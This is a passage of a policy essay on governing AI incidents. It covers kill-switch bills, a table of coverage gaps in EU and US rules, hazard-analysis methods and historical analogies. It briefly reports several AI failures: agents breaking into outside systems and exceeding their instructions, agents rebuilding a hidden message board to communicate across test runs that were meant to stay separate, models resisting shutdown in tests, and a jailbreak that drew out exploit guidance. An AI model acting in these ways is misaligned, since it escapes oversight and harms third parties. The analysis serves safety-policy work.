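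None of this has legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". In Congress, three House members have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the government stop models posing "a serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

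### A shutdown that has already happened

The US government has already caused a model to go offline without a kill switch law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

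The controls barred access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI correctly told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system, a common argument for the bill. But this episode suggests that the government can force a shutdown in some cases by using a law written for another purpose. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they depend on who uses a model, while a safety order should depend on what the model is doing. The order in this case stopped far more use than intended. A power designed for safety shutdowns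 could be more precise, but only if companies had prepared ways to suspend one capability or one group of users.

### Objections to shutdown powers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The objection about when to use it applies most to the California proposals and the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI observes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement that no instrument can measure. The Kill Switch Act is more specific, but its list of incidents includes any unintended goal. Read literally, that could cover a coding assistant that edits the wrong file.

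A stock market can halt trading at a precise threshold because everyone agrees how to measure a price. AI has no equivalent single number, but some useful signals are measurable, such as an agent connecting to a computer outside its test network or using a password nobody gave it. A developer could use these signals to automatically pause one group of agents, where a false alarm does little harm. Officials could reserve the power to shut down a whole model for cases that need judgement. The Kill Switch Act's graduated measures are a step toward this approach, but an automatic pause within the company would take effect much sooner than a federal order.

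The word "switch" is also misleading because a popular model runs as many copies at once, in data centres that may belong to several cloud companies. A stop command has to reach every copy, and Knight's disaster began with one missed server out of eight. The June suspension shows that a cooperative developer can cut off its users, which is easier than finding every copy. It doesn't show that the developer could stop agents that had already started programs on other people's machines. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

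Part of the solution is to put controls outside the system they restrain, like the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. A data centre can cut power or network access whatever the model does, and companies can revoke the passwords that agents use on other services. SB 1047's duty on operators of computing clusters would have helped, and the Kill Switch Act has no direct equivalent for cloud companies that only rent out computers. Regular drills would show whether a shutdown command reaches every copy of a model. None of these measures would stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

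A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, a sudden stop could delay care. Financial markets have had a mild version of this problem. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not value a fund while those shares were not trading.

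The Kill Switch Act would make DHS consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and an order would have to be proportionate. Rolling users back to an earlier version would often do less harm than turning everything off. But the earlier version may share the defect, and a hospital can switch to a backup only if it has set one up and tested it. Organisations that depend on a model need their own plan for losing it, whether the cause is a regulator's order or a power failure.

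The power to shut down a system can also be abused. An official who can shut down a company's main product within hours can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to punish criticism or win a concession in a contract dispute. The threat might never appear in a public record. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same department would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. Much of the evidence would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

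The bill's supporters can reply that DHS must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sues. Most of these checks, however, come after the shutdown. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect companies better but could delay an urgent shutdown by hours. A possible compromise is an order that expires after a few days unless a court extends it. The government could then act quickly on thin evidence but would have to show that evidence to a judge to keep the model offline longer.

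## Which AI failures have no mechanism

A shutdown power protects people only if a real failure would trigger it. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that its supporters cite. Counting laws would therefore overstate how well people are protected from AI failures. It is more informative to ask whether any rule would have required someone to respond to a past failure.

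A failure class counts as covered for one of the four functions if a rule requires a named party to act, either immediately or when an official orders it, and a real case meets the conditions that trigger the rule. The voluntary incident databases do not count because no one is required to report to them. California's SB 53 names the party that must report, but the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's conditions for reporting.

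### Nine failure classes and four functions

The table below applies both conditions in the EU and the United States as of 5 December 2026, with one test case for each class. It uses these terms:

- *In force*: a binding rule applies today.
- *Adopted*: a binding rule has passed but does not apply yet.
- *Voluntary*: official guidance, or a code that companies choose to sign, covers the case.
- *Proposed*: a bill or draft bill would cover it.
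- *No rule*, *missed* or *impossible*: the mechanism is absent. "Missed" means that a rule exists but its threshold or definition leaves the case out. "Impossible" means that nobody has the technical means to do the job.

Where several of the first four terms apply, the cell gives the one highest on the list.

| Failure class | Test case | Record | Stop | Retrieve | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
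| Wrong automated decision about a person | Benefits wrongly withdrawn in the Netherlands and Michigan | EU adopted, US no rule | EU in force, US no rule | EU adopted, US no rule | Both in force |
| Harmful behaviour of a hosted chatbot | A teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | EU in force, US missed | EU in force, US proposed | EU in force, US proposed | Both no rule |
| Agent exceeds its instructions and reaches outsiders | The Hugging Face breach | Both voluntary | Both voluntary | EU no rule, US voluntary | Both no rule |
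| Near miss inside a developer | A message board built by OpenAI's agents | EU missed, US voluntary | Both voluntary | Not needed | Not needed |
| Defect in open weights and models derived from them | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Both missed | Both impossible | Both impossible | Both no rule |
| One model's error repeated across many institutions | Alleged bias in Workday's hiring software | EU adopted, US no rule | EU in force, US no rule | EU adopted, US no rule | Both missed |
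| Harm from interacting agents with different owners | Pricing software at German petrol stations | Both no rule | Both no rule | Both no rule | Both no rule |
| Slow harm with no datable event | Polish doctors' loss of skill | Both missed | Both missed | Both missed | Both no rule |
| Harm to someone who never used the system | A hijacked German website | EU missed, US voluntary | Both no rule | Both no rule | Both no rule |

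Four of the 72 combinations need no mechanism, because a near miss leaves nothing to retrieve and nobody with a decision to appeal. Binding rules in force cover seven of the other 68, and only one of those seven is covered by an American rule. Several cells are judgement calls, and a different test case would change some of them. For example, for a refused bank loan in Colorado, the right to contest would count as adopted but not yet in force, because the state's law starts in January.

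A mechanism can also be "in force" without working well. Michigan's claimants had a right to appeal throughout the years when the state falsely accused them of fraud.

EU data protection regulators can already stop wrong decisions by ordering an organisation to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator used this power in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about a month. The duties to report and correct a faulty benefits system are in the AI Act's high-risk rules, which have been postponed. Those rules will require the provider to fix the system but not to reopen decisions the system has already influenced.

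For chatbots, the EU relies on its rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with those rules. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Code gives developers ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. A developer would have to report a similar death in Europe if its chatbot had contributed to it, though the developer might dispute that it had. SB 53 would not require a report, because it counts a death only when it results from something like a loss of control or stolen weights.

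The two chatbot cells are marked "proposed" on the assumption that officials would read the pending bills broadly. A single death might not be enough to trigger the bills.

### The weakest rows

Harm from interacting agents has no mechanism in any cell. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available around 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. One explanation is that each program learned that cutting prices was unprofitable because the other would match the cut. Drivers paid more, but an engineer who examined either program alone might have found nothing wrong.

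Competition law punishes firms that agree on prices, but an agreement is hard to prove when the programs never exchanged a message. No register listed the stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stock markets are better prepared, since regulators can reconstruct orders from many firms and a circuit breaker can halt trading for all of them at once. For AI agents, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests recording their identities, messages and task handoffs, and testing the whole system as well as its parts. Neither the EU nor the United States requires these measures for agents with different owners.

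Slow harm is hard to cover because reporting rules apply only when a specific event occurs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards, which suggests that they had come to depend on the software. The study was observational, and a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

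A 15-day reporting deadline would have had no start date. Medical device rules cover malfunctions and injuries that a device may have caused, but here the device was switched off and had worked as intended. Withdrawing the device would not restore the doctors' skill. The World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up over time. For these doctors, that could have meant regularly measuring their detection rate without the AI.

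A shared model can produce the same number of errors as several separate models and still do more damage. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 percent of them, for a total of 50,000 wrong refusals. If the lenders' errors are independent, about one person will be refused by all five, since 0.1⁵ × 100,000 = 1. If the lenders share a model that makes the same errors each time, all five will refuse the same 10,000 people. A registry that counted only wrong refusals would record 50,000 in both cases.

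Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, concerns this kind of failure. Mobley says that more than 100 employers using the software rejected him, and alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. An appeal to one employer would have left the other rejections in place, so the table marks the right to contest as missed. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, so a single lawsuit may be able to address rejections by many employers.

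Using different models may not fully solve the problem. In a 2025 study of hundreds of language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weights model, used far too little computing power to reach the thresholds in the EU or California rules, so nobody had to report its defects under them. Nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone who retrains a model can also create a defect that the original lacked. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern models while they are in use and finds that such retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the platform that hosts it can survive.

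Near misses are technically much easier to record, but nobody is required to record them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the United Nations panel's brief describes how OpenAI's agents used a message board to communicate between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another board. That was a clear warning that the first fix had failed, even if the board had harmed nobody outside.

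Developers can find near misses by searching test transcripts. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of them and found four break-ins by its own models. These were already incidents, but Anthropic could have looked for near misses in the same search.

Officials have some indirect ways to learn about near misses. METR explains that large developers must send California a summary of catastrophic risks from internal AI use, normally every three months. California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Each large developer must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. If a company promised in its framework to report near misses, this voluntary practice would become binding, which also gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise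 out.

Someone who has never used an AI system may not know that one harmed them. The owner of the hijacked German website, for example, could not have appealed to OpenAI without knowing that its agents were involved, and that became public only months later. In principle, people in the EU can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but this owner would also have faced the dispute over whether the Act applies to models being tested.

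From January, New York's RAISE Act will let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Act gives them no right to sue. The Act also uses nearly the same narrow definition of an incident as California does, so a hijacked website would probably not qualify.

### When a ban does the work

Some outsiders have better protection because the EU has banned the product that harms them. AI "nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The person in the photograph is usually not the app's user, and the image may have spread widely before they can report it or appeal. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

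The ban forbids anyone to market, put into service or use a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. This requirement makes the ban work like an interlock, since it should prevent the image from being made.

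The ban, like many rules, seems to be a response to a scandal. The Commission's draft of the amendment, published in November 2025, did not include it. Around the new year, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs on the social network X, and legislators added the ban over the following months.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the EU ban took effect, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. That is too early to judge the law, but many such sites operate anonymously or from abroad, where fines are hard to collect. The ban also doesn't remove existing images. The US Take It Down Act covers the images but not the apps that make them. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within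 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

A ban suits a product with almost no legitimate use. It would be a poor remedy for faulty hiring software or an error-prone AI agent, because people want those products to exist and work properly.

### Three kinds of gap

The 46 cells with no mechanism of any status have three different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of gap | Cells | Example | What could close it |
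|---|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | 29 | Interacting agents | A new duty on a named party |
| The rule's threshold or definition misses the case | 13 | Near misses in the EU | An amended definition or number |
| The function is technically impossible | 4 | Recalling downloaded weights | Prevention before release, or controls at hosting services |

Fixing a threshold is usually easier than adding a missing rule, because the office, forms and penalties already exist. The thresholds for advanced models are mostly based on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk.

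Ansari argues that these numbers are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ with these methods. That would put the model below the EU threshold by a factor of ten and California's by a factor of a hundred. METR notes that the EU's AI Office can decide to cover a model below the threshold, which partly addresses the problem. California would need to change its law or add a different test.

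Legislators can also choose a narrow threshold deliberately. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the laws in California, New York and Illinois, arguing that required transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for starting with few duties, but a weaker one for defining incidents narrowly, because legislators need reports to learn which further duties would help.

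Companies and officials may call a gap impossible to close when closing it is only expensive. For hosted models, Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products, so the missing parts are often a legal duty and a reliable way to check compliance. This depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

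The opposite mistake is to write a law that nobody can obey. If a law required the recall of every copy of an open-weight model, the "impossible" cells would change to "in force", but no copies would be retrieved.

### The calendar of duties

All four "adopted" cells depend on the EU's high-risk rules, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed in July. According to National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery will apply from August 2028. The same regulation also added the nudification ban, which AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists among the main changes.

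| Date | Place | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53, including incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Nudification ban; machine-readable marks on AI output from systems already on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | EU | New product liability rules that cover software |
| 31 December 2026 | US | White House deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors |
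| 1 January 2027 | New York, Illinois | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado, California | Rights concerning automated decisions |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Safety frameworks and yearly outside audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

If the EU keeps to these dates, it will have ten cells in force by the end of 2027 instead of six. The EU has already moved the dates once, so companies may expect it to move them again. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer followed its own framework and published the required reports. METR points out that the law does not require auditors to judge whether the models are safe.

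In Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identify three serious bills on advanced AI besides the Kill Switch Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws:

- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
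- *The FRONTIER Act*, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it, would require incident reports and audits that depend on a developer's size.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them even internally, which could bring some near misses to light. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

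The SAFE AI Act would do the most for the weakest rows. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If the president signed it in January 2027, those other measures would begin in July 2028, after the main date for the EU's high-risk rules. The account by Hashim and colleagues doesn't suggest that any of the bills deals with slow harm or with agents that cause damage only in combination.

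The bills are far from certain to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### How ready are 24 countries?

The EU and the United States are not unusual in having few arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published an assessment of 24 countries in November 2026. A group mainly from Chinese research institutions wrote it, and one of the group's two leaders works at the University of Cambridge. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, including the United States, France and Japan. Eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and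 India.

The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and grouped the questions under 22 indicators. For each indicator, they placed each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, based on which key arrangements it had, not on a total score. The assessment calls arrangements "relatively stable" if they reach tier S or A. It covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026.

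Six of the 24 countries (25 percent) reached one of the top two tiers for incident reporting and near-miss sharing, compared with 16 for setting and updating standards. Five (21 percent) did so for controlling risks after deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system. Five also did so for the indicator covering data, supply chains and open-source models.

The incident figure probably overstates how common near-miss reporting is. To reach tier A, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one incident it has handled. Near misses are not required. They can help a country reach tier S, but a country can also qualify without them if officials have responded to an incident listed in a public database. The number of countries that share near misses could therefore be well below six.

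Other features of the method could make countries look less prepared than they are. "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so countries that publish little may be underrated. To reach the top tiers for deployment control, a country must also have suspended or restricted a system since 2024, so a country that has good powers but has had no occasion to use them would fall short.

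The 24 results are also not fully independent, because France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU regulations. The researchers chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and they warn against applying the percentages to the rest of the world. None of the 22 indicators is devoted to a person's right to have a decision reviewed, so the assessment provides little information about the fourth function. Even so, the finding that many countries write standards while few collect incident reports is consistent with the EU and US rows.

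### Does general law already cover these cases?

The table leaves out most ordinary law, which courts have applied to new technologies for centuries without needing a special statute for each one. Someone who carelessly injures another person can be liable for negligence, a company that deceives its customers violates consumer protection law, and breaking into a computer is a crime. These laws apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model, and judges can apply them to failures that no legislator foresaw.

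The response to the Hugging Face breach gives this objection some support. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to keep all records of the incident and saying it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August, and California's did the same on 30 September. California was therefore using general law to demand evidence about an incident that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report.

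General law can serve the other functions too. A court can order a company to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. New AI rules also often depend on older law for enforcement. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a violation of the state's new act will count as a deceptive trade practice under its existing consumer protection law.

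But general law usually needs a victim who knows about the harm, can prove who caused it and can afford to sue. The owner of the hijacked website lacked this information for months. A near miss causes no damage, so nobody has a negligence claim. In the petrol study, a driver would have to show which of two programs raised the price, even though the two raised it together. A patient whose doctor missed a growth would struggle to prove that the doctor had lost the skill to find it.

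Computer crime law fits agents poorly because it was written for human intruders. The main US statute punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorisation. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the break-in, but no one at OpenAI directed the individual steps against Hugging Face. A negligence claim would not require intent, but Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that this caused its losses.

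The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. However, it covers only harm to individuals, including injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it covers only products that reach the market after the deadline.

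Older products show that general law left gaps before special mechanisms existed. In 1937 officials could seize Massengill's poisonous medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Had the company called it a "solution", they would have had no legal ground to seize it. Seven years after the 1959 judgment about the Buick's brakes, carmakers were still keeping quiet about other defects. A judgment for one injured person did not set rules for every carmaker on whom to notify, by what date or in what words.

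General law therefore works best for AI failures that are large, have a clear date and can be traced to one company with money. That describes the Hugging Face breach fairly well, and perhaps the Workday case. General law helps much less with near misses, slow harm and interacting agents, where a victim may not exist yet, may not know about the harm or may have nobody in particular to sue.

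## Designing a mechanism before the incident

General law mostly takes effect only once a victim can sue, so it is unlikely to close these gaps before someone gets hurt. Closing them earlier requires predicting a failure and designing a mechanism for it. Engineers have been predicting failures for decades through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm.

### Six ways to search for a failure

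| Method | What it starts from | What people do | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts | Ask how each part could fail and score each failure | A ranked list of failures |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A diagram of a process and the purpose of each stage | Apply words such as "more", "no" and "other than" to each stage | Possible deviations, with causes and safeguards |
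| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to avoid and a map of who controls what | Look for commands that would be unsafe, and for what could lead to them | Constraints the system must meet |
| Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) | Data on how often parts and people fail | Link failures into sequences and combine their probabilities | The estimated odds of each accident |
| Precursor analysis | Records of near misses | Calculate how close each one came to an accident | A ranking of near misses |
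| Tabletop exercise | An invented incident and the people who would handle it | Talk through the response step by step | Gaps in plans, contacts and authority |

In FMEA, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, a team examines a system part by part. In a bank's AI system for deciding on loans, one part is the data feed that supplies each applicant's income. If the feed sends a blank and the model reads it as zero, the bank will refuse people it should accept. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice, then ranks the failures by multiplying the three scores. This ranking can mislead, because a rare catastrophe (10 × 1 × 5 = 50) falls below a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5 = 100) when both score 5 for how hard they are to notice. The team also considers only one broken part at a time, so FMEA would probably have missed the problem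 at the German petrol stations, where neither pricing program was broken.

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. A team states what should happen at each stage of a process, then changes the statement with a guide word such as "other than". For an AI agent, "the model fills in the practice form" might become "the model fills in some other form", which is how Anthropic's model came to file real visa applications. That deviation is easy to pick out in hindsight, but a team working before the incident would write down hundreds, most of which would never happen.

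Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed STPA for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then maps who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, the team asks whether it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it unnecessarily, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, the team works out what could cause each of these errors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration could be especially hard to get right for AI, because people and AI systems act at such different speeds.

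A team can turn a hazard into a design rule without waiting for an incident, by stating the hazard's opposite. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for a model whose abilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards. The first rule is that safeguards must always match what the model can do. The second requires the system to detect any mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the safeguards can handle. This second rule is a rough specification for a stop mechanism.

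Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds numerical estimates to the analysis of possible failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. The likelihood that several safeguards fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent and each misses 1 percent of its break-in attempts. Both will miss one attempt in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they run on the same model and miss the same attempts.

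Precursor analysis applies the same arithmetic to past events. If three of four safeguards failed in a near miss, and the last one fails one time in 50, the event had a 2 percent chance of becoming an accident. An event that left two such safeguards working had a 0.04 percent chance, assuming they fail independently, so the first event deserves attention sooner. The NRC has run such a programme since 1979. An AI regulator would struggle to copy it because developers have no duty to report near misses.

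A tabletop exercise tests people more than machines. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough and that realistic exercises expose blind spots before an attack does. An exercise about an agent breaking into a foreign government's website might have shown OpenAI that its best contact in Australia was a general inbox. The federal guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA recommends such exercises. It also tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, which is a useful assumption when writing a scenario.

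All six methods depend on the imagination of the people using them. They're good at finding failures that someone on the team could have described if asked the right question, but much worse at finding others.

### How much a clean test record proves

Developers also test systems directly, and a run of tests without a failure is more reassuring the longer it is. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained what statisticians call the rule of three to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

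The 3 comes from asking how high the true rate *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of seeing no event in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we treat a chance below 5 percent as surprising, the limit is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

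A system that passes 300 independent trials could still fail about 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million runs. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found four break-ins, or roughly one in 35,000. If those runs were typical, a test of 300 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including a break-in.

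The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Running nearly the same test 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. The limit is also not a forecast of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. If similar agents have broken out once in 35,000 runs, that rate is a better starting point for a new agent than 1 percent, though the new agent may be more capable.

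### Reactors, recombinant DNA and the year 2000

One of the most ambitious attempts to anticipate failures was a three-year, $3 million US government study of nuclear reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, explains that the agency promoting nuclear power wanted to convince the public that such accidents were very unlikely. Rasmussen's team greatly improved the existing methods but had little data. Its 1975 report put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the executive summary presented these low odds with far more confidence than the data justified.

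A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

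Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, so it was right about the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Its estimate of the probability, one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, looks less accurate. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, which put the chance of a meltdown in that period at only about 2.5 percent. One accident cannot show whether the estimate was too low or the country was unlucky. The team had also analysed only two reactors in detail, neither built by the company that supplied Three Mile Island.

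A more specific warning had come in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor of similar design. Its operators also cut back the emergency cooling before they understood the problem, but they recovered in time. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator recalls being in disbelief that staff at Three Mile Island had not known about the incident. The warning had failed to reach them, just as the United crew's warning in 1974 never reached TWA.

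The foresight was good, but most of the response came after the accident. Commissions then called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, rules and inspections. Wellock adds that risk assessment became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe.

Geneticists acted earlier. By 1974 they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating a bacterium that spread disease or cancer. A group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes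 of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

No epidemic followed. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start, and the lack of an epidemic barely helps us tell which. Suppose, for illustration, that we start out thinking the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real danger has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident over a period of years without precautions and a 5 percent chance with them. After one such period with precautions and no accident, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the danger is real only from 50 to 49 percent. If scientists then drop the precautions for a similar period and still see no accident, it falls to about 32 percent.

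Relaxing the rules therefore taught scientists things that keeping them could not have. Direct experiments also helped. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. In hindsight, the original rules were probably stricter than necessary. The scientists' best decision may have been to adopt rules they could loosen as they learned. However, the meeting did not address deliberate misuse, which no laboratory precaution would have prevented.

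The year 2000 problem was easier to predict than either of the others. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew the cause and the date, and they could test a repair by moving a computer's clock forward. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The year 2000 faults that people missed are good evidence that unrepaired programs could harm people. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. This doesn't show that the whole $100 billion spent was necessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few serious failures, which gave some people evidence for concluding that the spending had been a waste.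 But those countries depended less on old computer systems, and they benefited from repairs that American and British suppliers had already made to products sold everywhere.

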